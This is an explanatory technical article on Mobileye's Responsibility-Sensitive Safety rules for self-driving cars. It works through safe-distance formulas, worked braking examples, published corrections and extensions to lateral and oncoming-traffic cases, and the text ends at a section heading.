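# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS): writing down acceptable driving for autonomous vehicles, and where written rules run out

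## What RSS is and why its authors wanted written rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for autonomous vehicles. The rules determine how hard a self-driving car may accelerate, when it must brake and how sharply it may move sideways, given the positions and speeds of the road users around it. A car that follows them should never cause a crash, though another driver may still crash into it. The rules come from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems that was then part of Intel. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set them out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, presented them that October at the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul, together with a software design. Solomon reported in *Mobileye's CEO sets out formula for safe and cheap self-driving cars*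 that Shashua believed the design would make such cars cheap enough for mass production.

The authors feared a "winter of autonomous driving", like the slump that followed inflated promises about artificial intelligence in the 1980s. They thought it could happen if nobody could demonstrate that the cars were safe, or if the cars were too expensive to build by the million. RSS is their answer to the first danger. The second explains why they did not want to make cars safe by making them overly cautious. An over-defensive car confuses human drivers and blocks traffic, and they doubted that such a car could ever spread beyond a few cities.

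### Where RSS sits in a self-driving system

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide the work of a self-driving car into three stages: sensing, planning and acting. Sensing turns the signals from cameras and other sensors into a picture of the surroundings. In planning, software called the driving policy chooses what to do next, such as changing lanes, overtaking another car or waiting. Acting turns that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands.

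RSS applies to planning, and only sets limits on it. When a car comes up behind a slow lorry on a motorway, the driving policy determines whether the car stays behind or overtakes. RSS tests whether the acceleration and steering in each command stay within the limits that apply at that moment with respect to the lorry, the car in the next lane and every other road user. A command within those limits is an acceptable action. The car whose commands are tested is the ego vehicle.

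Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as a way to break safety down into concrete, checkable conditions, more than a guide to driving. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) compares RSS to a contract that constrains each vehicle's outward behaviour, whatever software runs inside. The conditions can be checked even if the driving policy is a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret, so long as another part of the car reports the positions and speeds of other road users.

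*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as combining an obligation to avoid aggressive driving with permission to drive assertively, where the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts.

Some developers no longer build in three stages. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) lists modular pipelines, pure end-to-end learning (one network that goes from sensor input to driving command) and a structured middle path as the current options. Mobileye has kept separate stages, and its *Compound AI* (2025) describes using RSS to encode safety principles that "don't need to be learned".

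An autonomous car can crash because a chip fails or a program contains a bug. Protection against such faults is called functional safety, and the car industry has a well-developed standard for it, ISO 26262, which sets target failure rates for hardware and prescribes how engineers should write and test software. A car can also crash with every component working as designed, because its logic leads it to pull out into a gap that is too small. Nominal safety concerns whether working software makes safe decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found no standard for it when they wrote, and RSS addresses only this kind of safety. A proof that a driving policy obeys RSS does not show that the brakes will work or that the cameras will detect a lorry.

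### The case against proof by mileage

It is harder for a company to show that its driving policy makes good decisions than to show that its sensing works. RSS's authors thought the sensing problem was manageable because engineers can run the software on recorded drives and compare its output with what was really there. Engineers can't test planning this way because other people react to what the car does. A recording contains their reactions to the old software, and new software would have provoked different ones. Planning therefore has to be tested in real driving, and the usual proposal in 2017 was to drive a great many miles and count the crashes.

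Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected to proving safety by counting test miles. They estimated that human drivers have about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per hour of driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a million hours is 30 million miles, so a test fleet would have to drive more than that just to show that it matched human drivers. They assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, a figure they took from air bags and aviation standards. That would require a billion hours, or 30 billion miles. Changing even one line of the planning code would restart the count, because the earlier miles can't show whether the change introduced a new fault.

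Even driving that distance without a crash would be weaker evidence than it seems. A lemma in the paper shows that if a car crashes on average once in some number of hours, a tester who drives it for that many hours has at least a 13.5 percent chance of seeing no crash. The bound is loose, and the true figure is close to 37 percent when crashes are rare. A crash-free record of that length therefore cannot distinguish the flawed car from one that never crashes. For 95 percent confidence, the tester needs roughly three times as many hours, all without a crash.

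The paper's input figures are rough and understate the driving required. They work out at more than three deaths per 100 million miles, while the US rate in 2024 was about 1.2. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock independently put the requirement at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with regard to deaths and injuries.

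The weaker step is the thousandfold target, which is an assumption about what the public will tolerate. Two of the three authors have since changed the target. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) asks that a self-driving system fail no more often than human drivers do. Testing this looks far less hopeless now that robotaxi fleets have driven enough for comparisons of their more common crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua still consider the statistic insufficient. Human averages include drunk and distracted drivers, so they are a low standard for a machine, and people also judge one another by whether they took reckless risks, even when those risks ended well. The paper therefore also requires that the system eliminate unreasonable risk and that the company be open about where it draws the line. This seems a better argument for written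 rules than the need to drive 30 billion miles, because it would hold even if driving that far were easy.

The paper examines the shortcuts for measuring safety that were available in 2017. Some companies counted disengagements, the moments when a human safety driver has to take over, because these are far more frequent than crashes. But a company can keep the count low by testing on quiet roads, and near-crashes may be a poor guide to the rare, difficult crashes that matter most.

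Others proposed driving the billions of miles in simulation. The RSS paper responds with a hypothetical case. Engineers check a simulator against the road using one driving policy and find it accurate to within one crash in a billion hours. They then install a new policy that, once in a hundred million hours, makes an odd move that confuses the humans nearby and ends in a crash. The simulator doesn't model that confusion, because the old policy never provoked it, so it misses a fault ten times as frequent as the target allows. This is a reason not to treat simulation as proof of safety, but engineers can still use simulators to look for faults.

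A third group wanted to list the situations a car can meet and test it on each. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replied that developers may tune a car to the list, much as a machine-learning model can fit its training examples and fail on new ones. Even if developers avoid this, they argued, the case for expecting good performance in other situations is weak. A similar objection applies to RSS because, as Hasuo explains, its rules are also written for one scenario at a time, such as cars in a single lane, a cut-in or a crossing. A proved rule covers far more than a test run, since it holds for every combination of speeds and gaps within its scenario and a test run samples just one, but neither covers a scenario that nobody has listed.

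*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, extends their doubts about mileage from testing to training. It argues that a network trained to imitate human drivers improves very slowly on rare events, because the routine examples, each showing only one of several correct choices, keep adding noise. At the slow rate of improvement the paper borrows from language models, cutting the error a hundredfold would take about 10<sup>20</sup> times as much data. The derivation uses a deliberately simple network and invented data, and Mobileye sells the alternative, so the result is best taken as a reason to doubt that more data will be enough. The paper says it does not rule out end-to-end learning.

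### From "never in a crash" to "never the cause of one"

If observation cannot provide the guarantee, perhaps a proof can, but first we have to decide what to prove. We cannot prove that the car will never be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show this with a drawing of a car in the middle lane of a busy road, with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. The surrounded car has no such action, because if a neighbouring car swerves into it, it cannot escape by braking, accelerating or steering. It cannot avoid such positions either, since ordinary traffic on a three-lane motorway creates them all the time.

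Any guarantee must therefore assume something about what other drivers will do, and RSS bases its assumption on the law. Tort law, under which people claim compensation for harm others have done them, imposes a duty of care, which requires anyone whose acts could foreseeably injure others to take reasonable care to avoid it. Reasonable care is the care a prudent person would have taken in the circumstances. A judge or jury applies this standard afterwards, one case at a time.

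Software needs the duty of care specified in numbers beforehand. RSS attempts to do this, and its authors call it an interpretation of the law. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, thought machines well suited to such a standard because their reaction time and braking power are always known and they are never distracted. Under RSS, the ego vehicle must never cause an accident, and it must drive carefully enough to make up for the reasonable mistakes of others. RSS does not cover unreasonable events. Hasuo gives the example of a car that stops dead because a comet has hit it. The driver behind may well run into it, and nobody would hold that driver responsible.

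Critics soon suspected that RSS, as a model built on blame, was meant to protect manufacturers. Shashua called this a misunderstanding and gave the example of a car that has a green light but finds another vehicle blocking the junction, perhaps because its driver ran a red light. The first car has the legal right of way, but under RSS it is still at fault if it drives into the other vehicle. It may even break a traffic law to avoid a collision, for instance by crossing a solid line. But it may not cause a second collision to avoid the first, even one that looks milder, because it could miss something important, such as a baby in the back seat of the other car.

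The examples show that RSS requires more than legal innocence, but they do not make the suspicion groundless. Hasuo, who is sympathetic to RSS, lists among its benefits that a vehicle following its principles is not responsible for an accident, and notes that unclear liability is a heavy burden on companies that want to run self-driving cars. A clear standard of blame can serve both the public and the manufacturer, but how well it serves the public depends on what it requires.

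### Three goals for the rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their interpretation of the law to be sound, useful and efficiently verifiable.

A sound model agrees with human judgment about who is responsible for a crash, though the authors allow it to err on the side of caution by blaming the self-driving car in doubtful cases. A useful model permits a driving policy that keeps up with normal traffic. Either goal is easy to meet alone. A model that always blamed the self-driving car would be sound, but the car could never drive. If the model never blamed the car, it would permit any driving at all.

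Verification is difficult because a seemingly innocent action can lead to a crash some time later, which RSS's authors call a butterfly effect. In Shashua's example, a car merges aggressively, and the car behind it brakes, swerves into another lane and hits somebody there. No computer could trace every such chain of events in time. RSS avoids this search by writing each rule as a condition on the present state, such as a sufficient gap to the car ahead, paired with a proper response, such as braking at a given rate. If the response begins while the condition still holds, it provably keeps the car out of a collision. Hasuo describes this as reducing future safety to something that can be verified now, given the assumptions about other drivers.

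Soundness is the goal that cannot be proved. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) states the company's belief that a car following RSS will never cause an accident. But RSS defines causing an accident as failing to respond properly, so the claim is close to true by definition. Whether that definition matches people's judgments about who caused a crash is still an open question. Shashua invited critics to find a crash where the two disagree, and reported that Mobileye had found none among the 37 scenarios into which the US road-safety agency had sorted some six million crashes. That is decent evidence for familiar kinds of crash, but it is weaker than the six million figure suggests, because the comparison was with 37 types of crash, all from human driving.

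### The five principles

Behind the mathematics stand five informal principles, which a driving instructor would recognise:

1. Do not hit the car in front of you. Human learners get a rule of thumb for this, the two-second gap; RSS replaces it with a formula for the safe distance.
2. Do not cut in recklessly. A car needs enough room to the side as well as ahead, and a driver who squeezes into too small a gap answers for the result.
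3. Right of way is given, not taken. Priority at a junction does not entitle a car to hit someone who has failed to yield.
4. Be cautious where visibility is limited. Mobileye gives the example of a crowded school drop-off zone, where a child may step out from behind a parked car.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must. This applies even when somebody else created the danger, and even when the escape means crossing a lane line.

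Hasuo separates these principles from the rules proper, and the distinction matters to anyone judging a claim of compliance. The principles apply on any road, but no computer can check whether a cut-in was "reckless". A computer can check the rules, because they consist of quantities such as speeds and distances, but each rule holds only for the scenario its author had in mind. The ego vehicle must respect the principles, and the proof that it will not crash assumes that the drivers around it respect them too.

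## Setting the safe distance behind another car

Before a computer can check the first principle, "do not hit the car in front of you", we have to work out how much room the rear car needs. Automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have, usually uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, illustrate the weakness of this measure with a car at 10 m/s (36 km/h) behind another at 9.99 m/s. The gap closes so slowly that a system set to brake two seconds before impact does nothing until the cars are 2 centimetres apart. If the front car brakes hard at that point, the rear car will hit it.

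The RSS distance depends instead on what the front car might do next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a gap safe if the rear car can avoid a collision in the following sequence. The front car suddenly brakes, with any deceleration up to b_max. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may accelerate at up to a_max. It then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops. The gap runs from the front bumper of the rear car to the rear bumper of the front car.

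In the simplest version, both cars drive in the same direction along a single straight lane, and neither ever reverses. This version excludes reversing because of cases like a car that slows on a hill, rolls back and hits the car behind. Most people would blame the driver who rolled back, so a rule that always blamed the rear car would be wrong.

### The formula term by term

Let the ego vehicle be the rear car, driving at speed v_r, and let the front car drive at v_f. In the worst case that the definition allows, the front car brakes at the full b_max, while the ego vehicle accelerates at a_max for the whole response time and then brakes at only b_min. If the front car brakes more gently or the ego vehicle brakes harder, there is more room between them at every moment, so a gap that suffices in the worst case suffices in all the others. That gap is

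d = v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero, if the sum comes out negative.

The first two terms give the distance the ego vehicle covers before it reacts. At a steady speed it would cover v_r ρ, and the acceleration adds ½ a_max ρ². By the end of the response time its speed has risen to v_r + ρ a_max.

The third term is the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop from that higher speed. A car that brakes from speed v at a constant rate b takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is half of v, so it covers v²/(2b). The fourth term is the front car's stopping distance, calculated the same way. We subtract it because the front car also moves forward while it brakes, and the ego vehicle can use that stretch of road.

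Hasuo gives a set of example values: a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and at most 8 m/s² for the car in front. (Braking at 4 m/s² takes 4 m/s off a car's speed every second.) With both cars at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h, the four terms are

9.00 + 0.09 + 117.05 − 56.25 = 69.9 metres.

At that speed, 69.9 metres is about 2.3 seconds of driving, a little more than the two-second gap learners are taught. The response time accounts for only 9 metres of that distance. Nearly all the rest comes from the assumption that the front car may brake twice as hard as the ego vehicle. Other parameter values, and ice or slopes, can change the result greatly.

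With the same values, the slow pair of cars from *Vision Zero* would need a gap of about 11 metres. The result can also be negative, in which case the safe distance is zero. For example, if the ego vehicle is travelling at 19 m/s and the front car at 30 m/s, the result is −2.4 metres, so the front car would stop beyond the ego vehicle's stopping point even if the two started bumper to bumper.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, which doesn't by itself rule out a collision before then. Hasuo rules one out by going through the possible patterns of speed. If the ego vehicle is faster from the start, the gap shrinks until the ego vehicle stops. If it starts slower, the gap grows at first. But the front car is losing speed more quickly, so if the two speeds ever become equal, the ego vehicle is faster from then on and the gap shrinks until the ego vehicle stops. If the speeds never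 become equal, the gap only grows. In every pattern the gap is smallest at either the start or the end, so checking those two moments is enough.

All this depends on b_min being smaller than b_max. Hasuo states this assumption explicitly and calls it crucial. In the 2017 paper it appears only as an inequality inside the proof, so someone who copies the formula from the stated result will not see it.

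### What each car must do when the gap is too small

Two cars in a single lane are always too close sideways, so the situation becomes dangerous as soon as the gap between them falls below d. The ego vehicle must then make the proper response. For the first ρ seconds, it can do anything except accelerate harder than a_max. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it comes to a stop before the gap is safe, it must stay stopped until then.

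The front car also has a lighter duty: while the gap behind it is unsafe, it may not brake harder than b_max. It does not have to speed up, move over or otherwise help. Intel's open-source RSS library divides the duties the same way. According to Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*, if the ego vehicle is in front, the other vehicle has to brake and the library issues no lengthwise response for the ego vehicle.

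*Vision Zero* restates the proper response in terms of speed, using two curves that start at the danger threshold time. One shows the ego vehicle's speed if it accelerates at a_max for ρ seconds and then brakes at b_min, and the other shows the front car's speed if it brakes at b_max. The ego vehicle must never be faster than its curve, and the front car must never be slower than its own. This works because a car that is never faster than its curve never travels further than the calculation allowed.

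The same drive can satisfy one version and break the other. A car that brakes hard at once, then eases off to 3 m/s², may stay below its speed curve throughout and so satisfy the 2018 version. It breaks the 2017 version if it eases off while the gap is still unsafe. Anyone checking a claim of compliance therefore needs to know which version the company used.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced the curves to replace the braking pattern with a gentler one. They wanted a driver-assistance system that would step in early when a human driver got too close, and sudden hard braking could cause a rear-end crash. In their variant, the car increases its braking steadily until it reaches b_min, and the distance it covers while braking this way replaces the first three terms of the formula. The rest of the reasoning stays the same.

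### An example in which the front car brakes

Using the same parameter values as above, suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s with 75 metres between them, about 5 metres more than the safe distance. The front car then brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. To keep the example simple, the ego vehicle holds its speed for as long as the rule allows and then brakes at exactly 4 m/s².

| Time since the front car braked | Actual gap | Safe distance | Acceptable commands for the ego vehicle |
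|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 75.0 m | 69.9 m | Any |
| 0.17 s (danger threshold time) | 74.9 m | 74.9 m | Any acceleration up to 2 m/s², or any braking, for the next 0.3 s |
| 0.47 s (response time ends) | 74.1 m | 83.1 m | Braking at 4 m/s² or harder |
| 3.75 s (front car stops) | 40.3 m | 43.4 m | Braking at 4 m/s² or harder |
| 5.47 s (ego vehicle down to 10 m/s) | 17.1 m | 17.1 m | Any, while the gap remains safe |

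In the first half-second, the actual gap shrinks by less than a metre, but the safe distance grows by 13 metres. As the front car slows, it needs less road to stop, so the fourth term subtracts less. The rule therefore responds to the front car's loss of speed well before the gap looks alarming.

At two seconds, a command to brake at 5 m/s² is acceptable, but a command to brake at 3 m/s² is not. At 0.3 seconds both would have been acceptable, and so would a command to accelerate at 1 m/s². If the ego vehicle keeps braking at 4 m/s² until it stops, it ends up 4.6 metres behind the front car because it did not accelerate during the response time. Had it accelerated at the full 2 m/s² during that time, it would have stopped with no gap left.

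In the last row, the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 17.1 metres behind a stationary car, and may release the brake. If it does and holds its speed, the gap immediately becomes unsafe again and a new response time begins. Repeating this can't let it creep into the car ahead, because the safe distance at the start of each response time already allows for a full response time with acceleration. Here the ego vehicle could continue at 10 m/s for another 0.3 seconds, brake at 4 m/s² and stop 1.6 metres short of the stationary car.

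Even when both cars are stationary, the formula requires a gap of 13.5 centimetres with these values, because the ego vehicle could accelerate for 0.3 seconds before reacting. If it has stopped closer than that, it has to wait until the front car moves off.

### Why a complying car never hits the car ahead

A single proper response avoids a collision if the ego vehicle begins it in time and continues it to a stop. But a drive may contain thousands of dangerous moments, and the ego vehicle will often stop braking before it comes to a halt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction to extend the proof to the whole drive. They show that the drive begins safely and that each safe moment leads to another without a collision in between.

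The ego vehicle starts out parked. It has not hit anyone from behind, because it has not moved and no car reverses. The proper response forbids it to set off while the gap is unsafe, so the gap is safe when it starts to drive.

If the gap is safe at some moment, it either stays safe for the rest of the drive or later shrinks to the safe distance. If it stays safe, the cars cannot collide, because the gap would have to become unsafe before it reached zero. If it shrinks to the safe distance, the ego vehicle begins its proper response at the first moment this happens. The safe distance was calculated for that response, so the ego vehicle cannot hit the front car while it continues to respond that way.

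The response can end in two ways. Either the gap becomes safe again, or the ego vehicle stops while the gap is still unsafe. If it stops, it must stay there until the gap is safe, and nobody can back into it in the meantime. Once the gap is safe in either case, no collision has occurred, so we can repeat the argument for the rest of the drive.

The proof doesn't require a forecast of what the front car will do over the next minute, but it holds only if that car never brakes harder than b_max. If the front car does brake harder, because it has better brakes than the rule assumed or because it hits a wall, the step from one safe moment to the next fails and the ego vehicle may run into it. The proof also depends on the gap shrinking gradually, so that the ego vehicle begins to respond while the distance is still just sufficient. A car that cuts in from another lane can create an unsafe gap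 all at once, which a single-lane rule doesn't cover.

### Checking one car at a time

The ego vehicle usually has several cars around it, and the proper response to one might in principle conflict with the proper response to another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to prevent this. The ego vehicle checks itself against each road user separately. Each check on a car ahead sets an upper limit on acceleration, and the ego vehicle obeys the lowest. Suppose the check on the car directly ahead permits acceleration of up to 2 m/s², while the check on a slower car further along requires braking at 4 m/s² or more. Braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. More cars ahead may lower the limit, but the ego vehicle will always have an acceptable command.

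With these pairwise checks, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of road users. The proof also depends on them, because it considers two cars at a time. It would not extend to a whole road if obeying the rule for one pair could mean breaking it for another.

The paper gives an example of a sensible-looking addition that could spoil this. Considerate drivers sometimes speed up a little when they see someone approaching fast from behind. If the proper response included speeding up in this way, a car with a fast vehicle behind it and a braking vehicle in front would have to accelerate and brake at the same time. To resolve the conflict, the software would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation, and the safety proof would need a different method.

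This explains why the front car's duty is so light. RSS leaves out some help that a front car could give so that its rules never contradict one another. That seems reasonable on a crowded motorway, where a front car seldom has free road to accelerate into, but less clearly so on an empty road.

### Collisions in the middle of braking

The formula relies on the assumption that b_min is smaller than b_max. It can give too short a distance when the rear car has better brakes than the car in front. One might expect it to be over-cautious in that case, since the rear car ought to be in less danger. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) report finding this problem while modelling the rule for different braking abilities. Intel, then Mobileye's owner, supported the project.

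Take two cars at 30 m/s again. The ego vehicle has a response time of one second, and we leave out acceleration. The front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the ego vehicle, once it reacts, at 8 m/s². The formula gives

30 + 56.25 − 112.5 = −26.25 metres,

and therefore a safe distance of zero. The ego vehicle will indeed come to rest more than 26 metres behind the front car, if it gets that far.

During the response time, however, the front car slows to 26 m/s while the ego vehicle stays at 30, and the gap shrinks by 2 metres. The ego vehicle then brakes but remains faster for another second, until both cars are travelling at 22 m/s, and the gap shrinks by another 2 metres. After that, the gap grows. The ego vehicle therefore needs a starting gap of 4 metres. If it starts 3 metres behind, the gap is safe according to the formula, but the ego vehicle hits the front car after about 1.3 seconds.

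The impact in this example is mild, because the ego vehicle is less than 3 m/s faster than the car in front when it hits. A quicker response also reduces the distance needed, to 36 centimetres when ρ is 0.3 seconds. But Koopman and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen when the rear car approaches at a higher speed, and there a quick response is not enough. If the ego vehicle is doing 35 m/s behind a car doing 30 m/s, with the same brakes and a response time of 0.3 seconds, it needs about 6.5 metres, but the formula still gives zero.

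The correction adds up the two stretches over which the gap shrinks. During the response time the gap closes by

(v_r − v_f) ρ + ½ (a_max + b_max) ρ²

and at the end of it the ego vehicle is faster by

u = v_r − v_f + (a_max + b_max) ρ.

From then on it loses this extra speed at the rate b_min − b_max, so the gap closes by a further u² / (2 (b_min − b_max)) before the speeds are equal. If the ego vehicle has the better brakes and is still the faster car at the end of the response time, Koopman and colleagues use the sum of the two distances or the result of the original formula, whichever is larger. Otherwise they keep the original formula.

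Those two conditions are not enough, and a third is needed. Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving*, confirmed the problem but found that the correction sometimes requires more distance than necessary. In their example, the front car is travelling at 18 m/s and the rear car at 15 m/s, with acceleration of 3 m/s² during a response time of two seconds. The correction gives 38.2 metres, though 32.2 would be enough. Braking rates of 4 m/s² for the front car and 6 m/s² for the rear car reproduce both figures and explain the extra 6 metres. The correction uses the moment when the two speeds are equal, which the algebra places 5.5 seconds after the response time, when both cars have already stopped. The calculation continues their deceleration past zero, so it has both cars travelling backwards at 12 m/s at that moment.

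The missing condition is that the front car must still be moving when the speeds become equal, or equivalently, that the ego vehicle stops no later than the front car. Koopman and colleagues mention in their appendix that both cars have to be moving at the closest point, but they left this out of the list of conditions. The omission will not cause a crash, but a car that uses their version will sometimes keep a longer gap than it needs.

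Before RSS appeared, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, worked out the safe distance for a car that reacts instantly. They included the collision in mid-braking, with all three conditions, and checked the result by computer. Computer checking doesn't remove the RSS formula's assumption that b_min is smaller than b_max, though. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, also made that assumption in their machine-checked proof of the RSS rule.

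This problem doesn't affect the RSS definition of a safe distance, which requires that the cars not collide at any point. It comes from using the formula outside the range its proof covers. Whether the formula applies depends on the values a developer enters, not on what the real brakes can do. The original formula covers a car with excellent brakes as long as its developer enters a b_min below b_max, since braking harder than b_min only leaves more room. The formula can give an unsafe distance when a developer tries to shorten the gap by entering the ego vehicle's full braking power as b_min, together with a low b_max for, say, a heavy lorry ahead.

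A developer could also avoid the problem by never entering a b_min above b_max. In the first example, the developer would then assume braking of only 4 m/s² from the ego vehicle, and the formula would give 30 metres. This distance is safe but more than seven times what is needed, so the complete formula is worth using for cars meant to drive close together.

Setting b_min above b_max can also make the pairwise checks conflict. Suppose b_min is 8 m/s² and a single b_max of 4 m/s² applies to every front car, including the ego vehicle when someone is behind it. If the gaps ahead and behind are both unsafe, the ego vehicle must brake at 8 m/s² or harder for the car ahead and at no more than 4 m/s² for the car behind. A better distance formula does not resolve that conflict. The developer must also ensure that the ego vehicle's maximum allowed braking as a front car is at least as high as its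 minimum required braking as a rear car.

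## Extending the rules to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views

The single-lane rule assumes that both cars travel the same way, neither changes lanes, and the ego vehicle can see everything that matters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues drop these assumptions one at a time. They define a safe distance and a proper response for each new kind of encounter, chosen so that pairwise checks still work. They must also make choices that calculation can't settle, such as who must give way or how fast a child might reasonably run.

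### Turning a bent road into a straight one

Lanes bend, widen and narrow, so "behind" and "beside" need a definition. RSS models the middle of the lane as a smooth curve made of straight pieces and arcs. Every point in the lane then has two coordinates: its distance along the curve, and its position to the left or right as a fraction of the lane's width there. The middle is at 0 and the edges are at −½ and ½. In these coordinates any lane becomes a straight strip of constant width, and a car that is behind or to the left of another on the road is also behind or to the left of it in the strip. The method assumes that no lane is wider than half the radius of its bend, so a lane 3.5 metres wide needs a radius of at least 7 metres.

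RSS expresses a car's sideways position as a fraction of the lane's width because that width can change. A car that follows the edge of a widening lane gets further from the middle, but it isn't changing lanes. Its fractional position stays at ½, so RSS does not count it as moving sideways.

Later work has kept this method. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) defines its safe distances in the coordinates of the ego vehicle's lane. That works as long as one lane's coordinates make sense for both vehicles, but at a junction they often don't.

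### Room to the side

A moving car can't hold its sideways speed at exactly zero because every car wanders a little, so RSS ignores small wobbles. The developer chooses a small width μ, and a car counts as driving straight if it returns to its earlier sideways position before leaving a band of width μ centred on that position. If μ is 10 centimetres, the band reaches 5 centimetres to each side, so a car that weaves 2 centimetres to either side of its line counts as driving straight. The definition depends on the car's later positions, so a computer applying it to a neighbouring car in real time has to wait a moment or predict them.

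The safe sideways distance follows the same pattern as the safe distance behind another car. Both cars may accelerate towards each other at up to a_side during the response time, and then each slows its sideways movement at b_side or more until it stops drifting. A car that is moving towards its neighbour at sideways speed s covers

s ρ + ½ a_side ρ² + (s + ρ a_side)² / (2 b_side)

in that time. The safe distance is the sum of this amount for the two cars, plus μ.

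Suppose the response time is 0.3 seconds, a_side is 0.2 m/s², b_side is 0.8 m/s² and μ is 10 centimetres. The car on the left is drifting right at 0.5 m/s, and the car on the right is holding its line. The left car may move 35.5 centimetres sideways and the right car 1.1 centimetres, so after adding μ they need about 47 centimetres between them. If both hold their line, 12 centimetres is enough. If the left car drifts at 1 m/s and the right car holds its line, they need 1.12 metres.

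The formula printed in the paper is correct for two cars moving towards each other, but its braking term has the wrong sign if one of them is moving away. In the first example, if the right-hand car is moving away at 0.5 m/s, the definition requires 19 centimetres, but the printed formula gives 44 centimetres. The mistake makes the car too cautious, so it will not cause a crash.

When a dangerous situation calls for the sideways response, each car may accelerate sideways at no more than a_side during the response time. It must then slow its drift at b_side or harder until it is driving straight. After that it may stay where it is or move away, but it may not move closer. The car need only stop drifting, because if it had to move away, a car with neighbours on both sides would have to go left and right at once. A real car can't end its sideways movement abruptly, so the rule allows it to brake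 harder at first and ease off later, provided it covers no more distance in total. For an oddly shaped vehicle, such as an articulated lorry or a car with an open door, the calculation uses whichever point of the vehicle gives the worst case.

The value of a_side, 0.2 m/s², reflects how much swerving a driver should have to expect from others. It isn't a physical limit, since any car can swerve far harder.

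### When to brake and when to stop drifting

Two cars are in danger of colliding only when both the lengthwise and sideways distances between them are unsafe. Usually one distance has already been unsafe for some time, which is harmless by itself. Cars side by side on a motorway are too close lengthwise, and cars in a queue are too close sideways. The danger begins when the other distance also becomes unsafe, and the proper response depends on which distance that was. The cars must stop drifting sideways if it was the sideways distance, and the rear car must brake if it was the lengthwise one. If both became unsafe at the same instant, both responses apply.

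This gives "reckless cut-in" a definition. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 25 m/s and is about to move left, in front of a car doing 30 m/s. With the parameter values from the previous section, the safe gap between them is 87.1 metres. If the gap is at least that long when the ego vehicle gets too close sideways, the lengthwise distance can only become unsafe afterwards, and then the car behind has to brake. If the gap is shorter, the sideways distance became unsafe last, and the ego vehicle has to stop moving over, since the other car is going straight and already satisfies the sideways rule. The ego vehicle can also speed up to 30 m/s before changing lanes, which reduces the safe gap to 69.9 metres.

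A car 87 metres behind that is going 5 m/s faster will catch up in about 17 seconds, so this lane change may well make its driver slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allowed this deliberately. They rejected the stricter rule that a lane change must not affect anyone else's speed, because a car waiting for such a gap would block traffic. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) treats this as a sixth principle, that a car should not wait forever for a perfect gap.

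The response depends on which distance became unsafe last, so a snapshot of a dangerous moment isn't enough to determine what each car should do. Intel's open-source library stores each vehicle pair's last non-dangerous state and looks it up when danger begins. An investigator who has only the final second before a crash may lack the data showing which distance became unsafe last.

### Cars coming the other way

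The labels "front" and "rear" don't apply when two cars are driving towards each other. This happens when someone overtakes on a country road, or when a car ahead reverses quickly into a parking space, a case the single-lane rule left out. Both cars have to stop, so the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, assuming each car accelerates throughout its response time before braking.

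RSS requires the car on the wrong side to brake at b_min or more, and the car in its own lane only at some lower rate, b_correct. Suppose both are driving at 20 m/s, b_min is 4 m/s² and b_correct is 3 m/s². The car on the wrong side needs 59.1 metres to stop and the other needs 76.8, so the safe distance is 136 metres. If both had to brake at 4 m/s², it would be 118. An overtaking car must leave the extra 18 metres so that the oncoming driver can brake more gently.

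When two cars are driving towards each other, both must brake until they stop, and after that neither may drive towards the other. A car following another, by contrast, may stop braking once the gap is safe.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies RSS to the US road-safety agency's list of crash types, shows that who must respond depends on whether the sideways or lengthwise distance became unsafe last. In one case, a car drifts over the centre line when an oncoming car is already too close lengthwise. The sideways distance became unsafe last, so only the drifting car has to respond, and it is responsible if they crash. In the other case, a car has been on the wrong side for some time when the lengthwise distance becomes unsafe. Both drivers must brake, and if neither does, both are responsible under RSS, including the one who never left the correct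 lane. People do expect a driver who sees a car coming straight at them to brake, though that driver may find it harsh to be held responsible.

### Escaping a danger that someone else created

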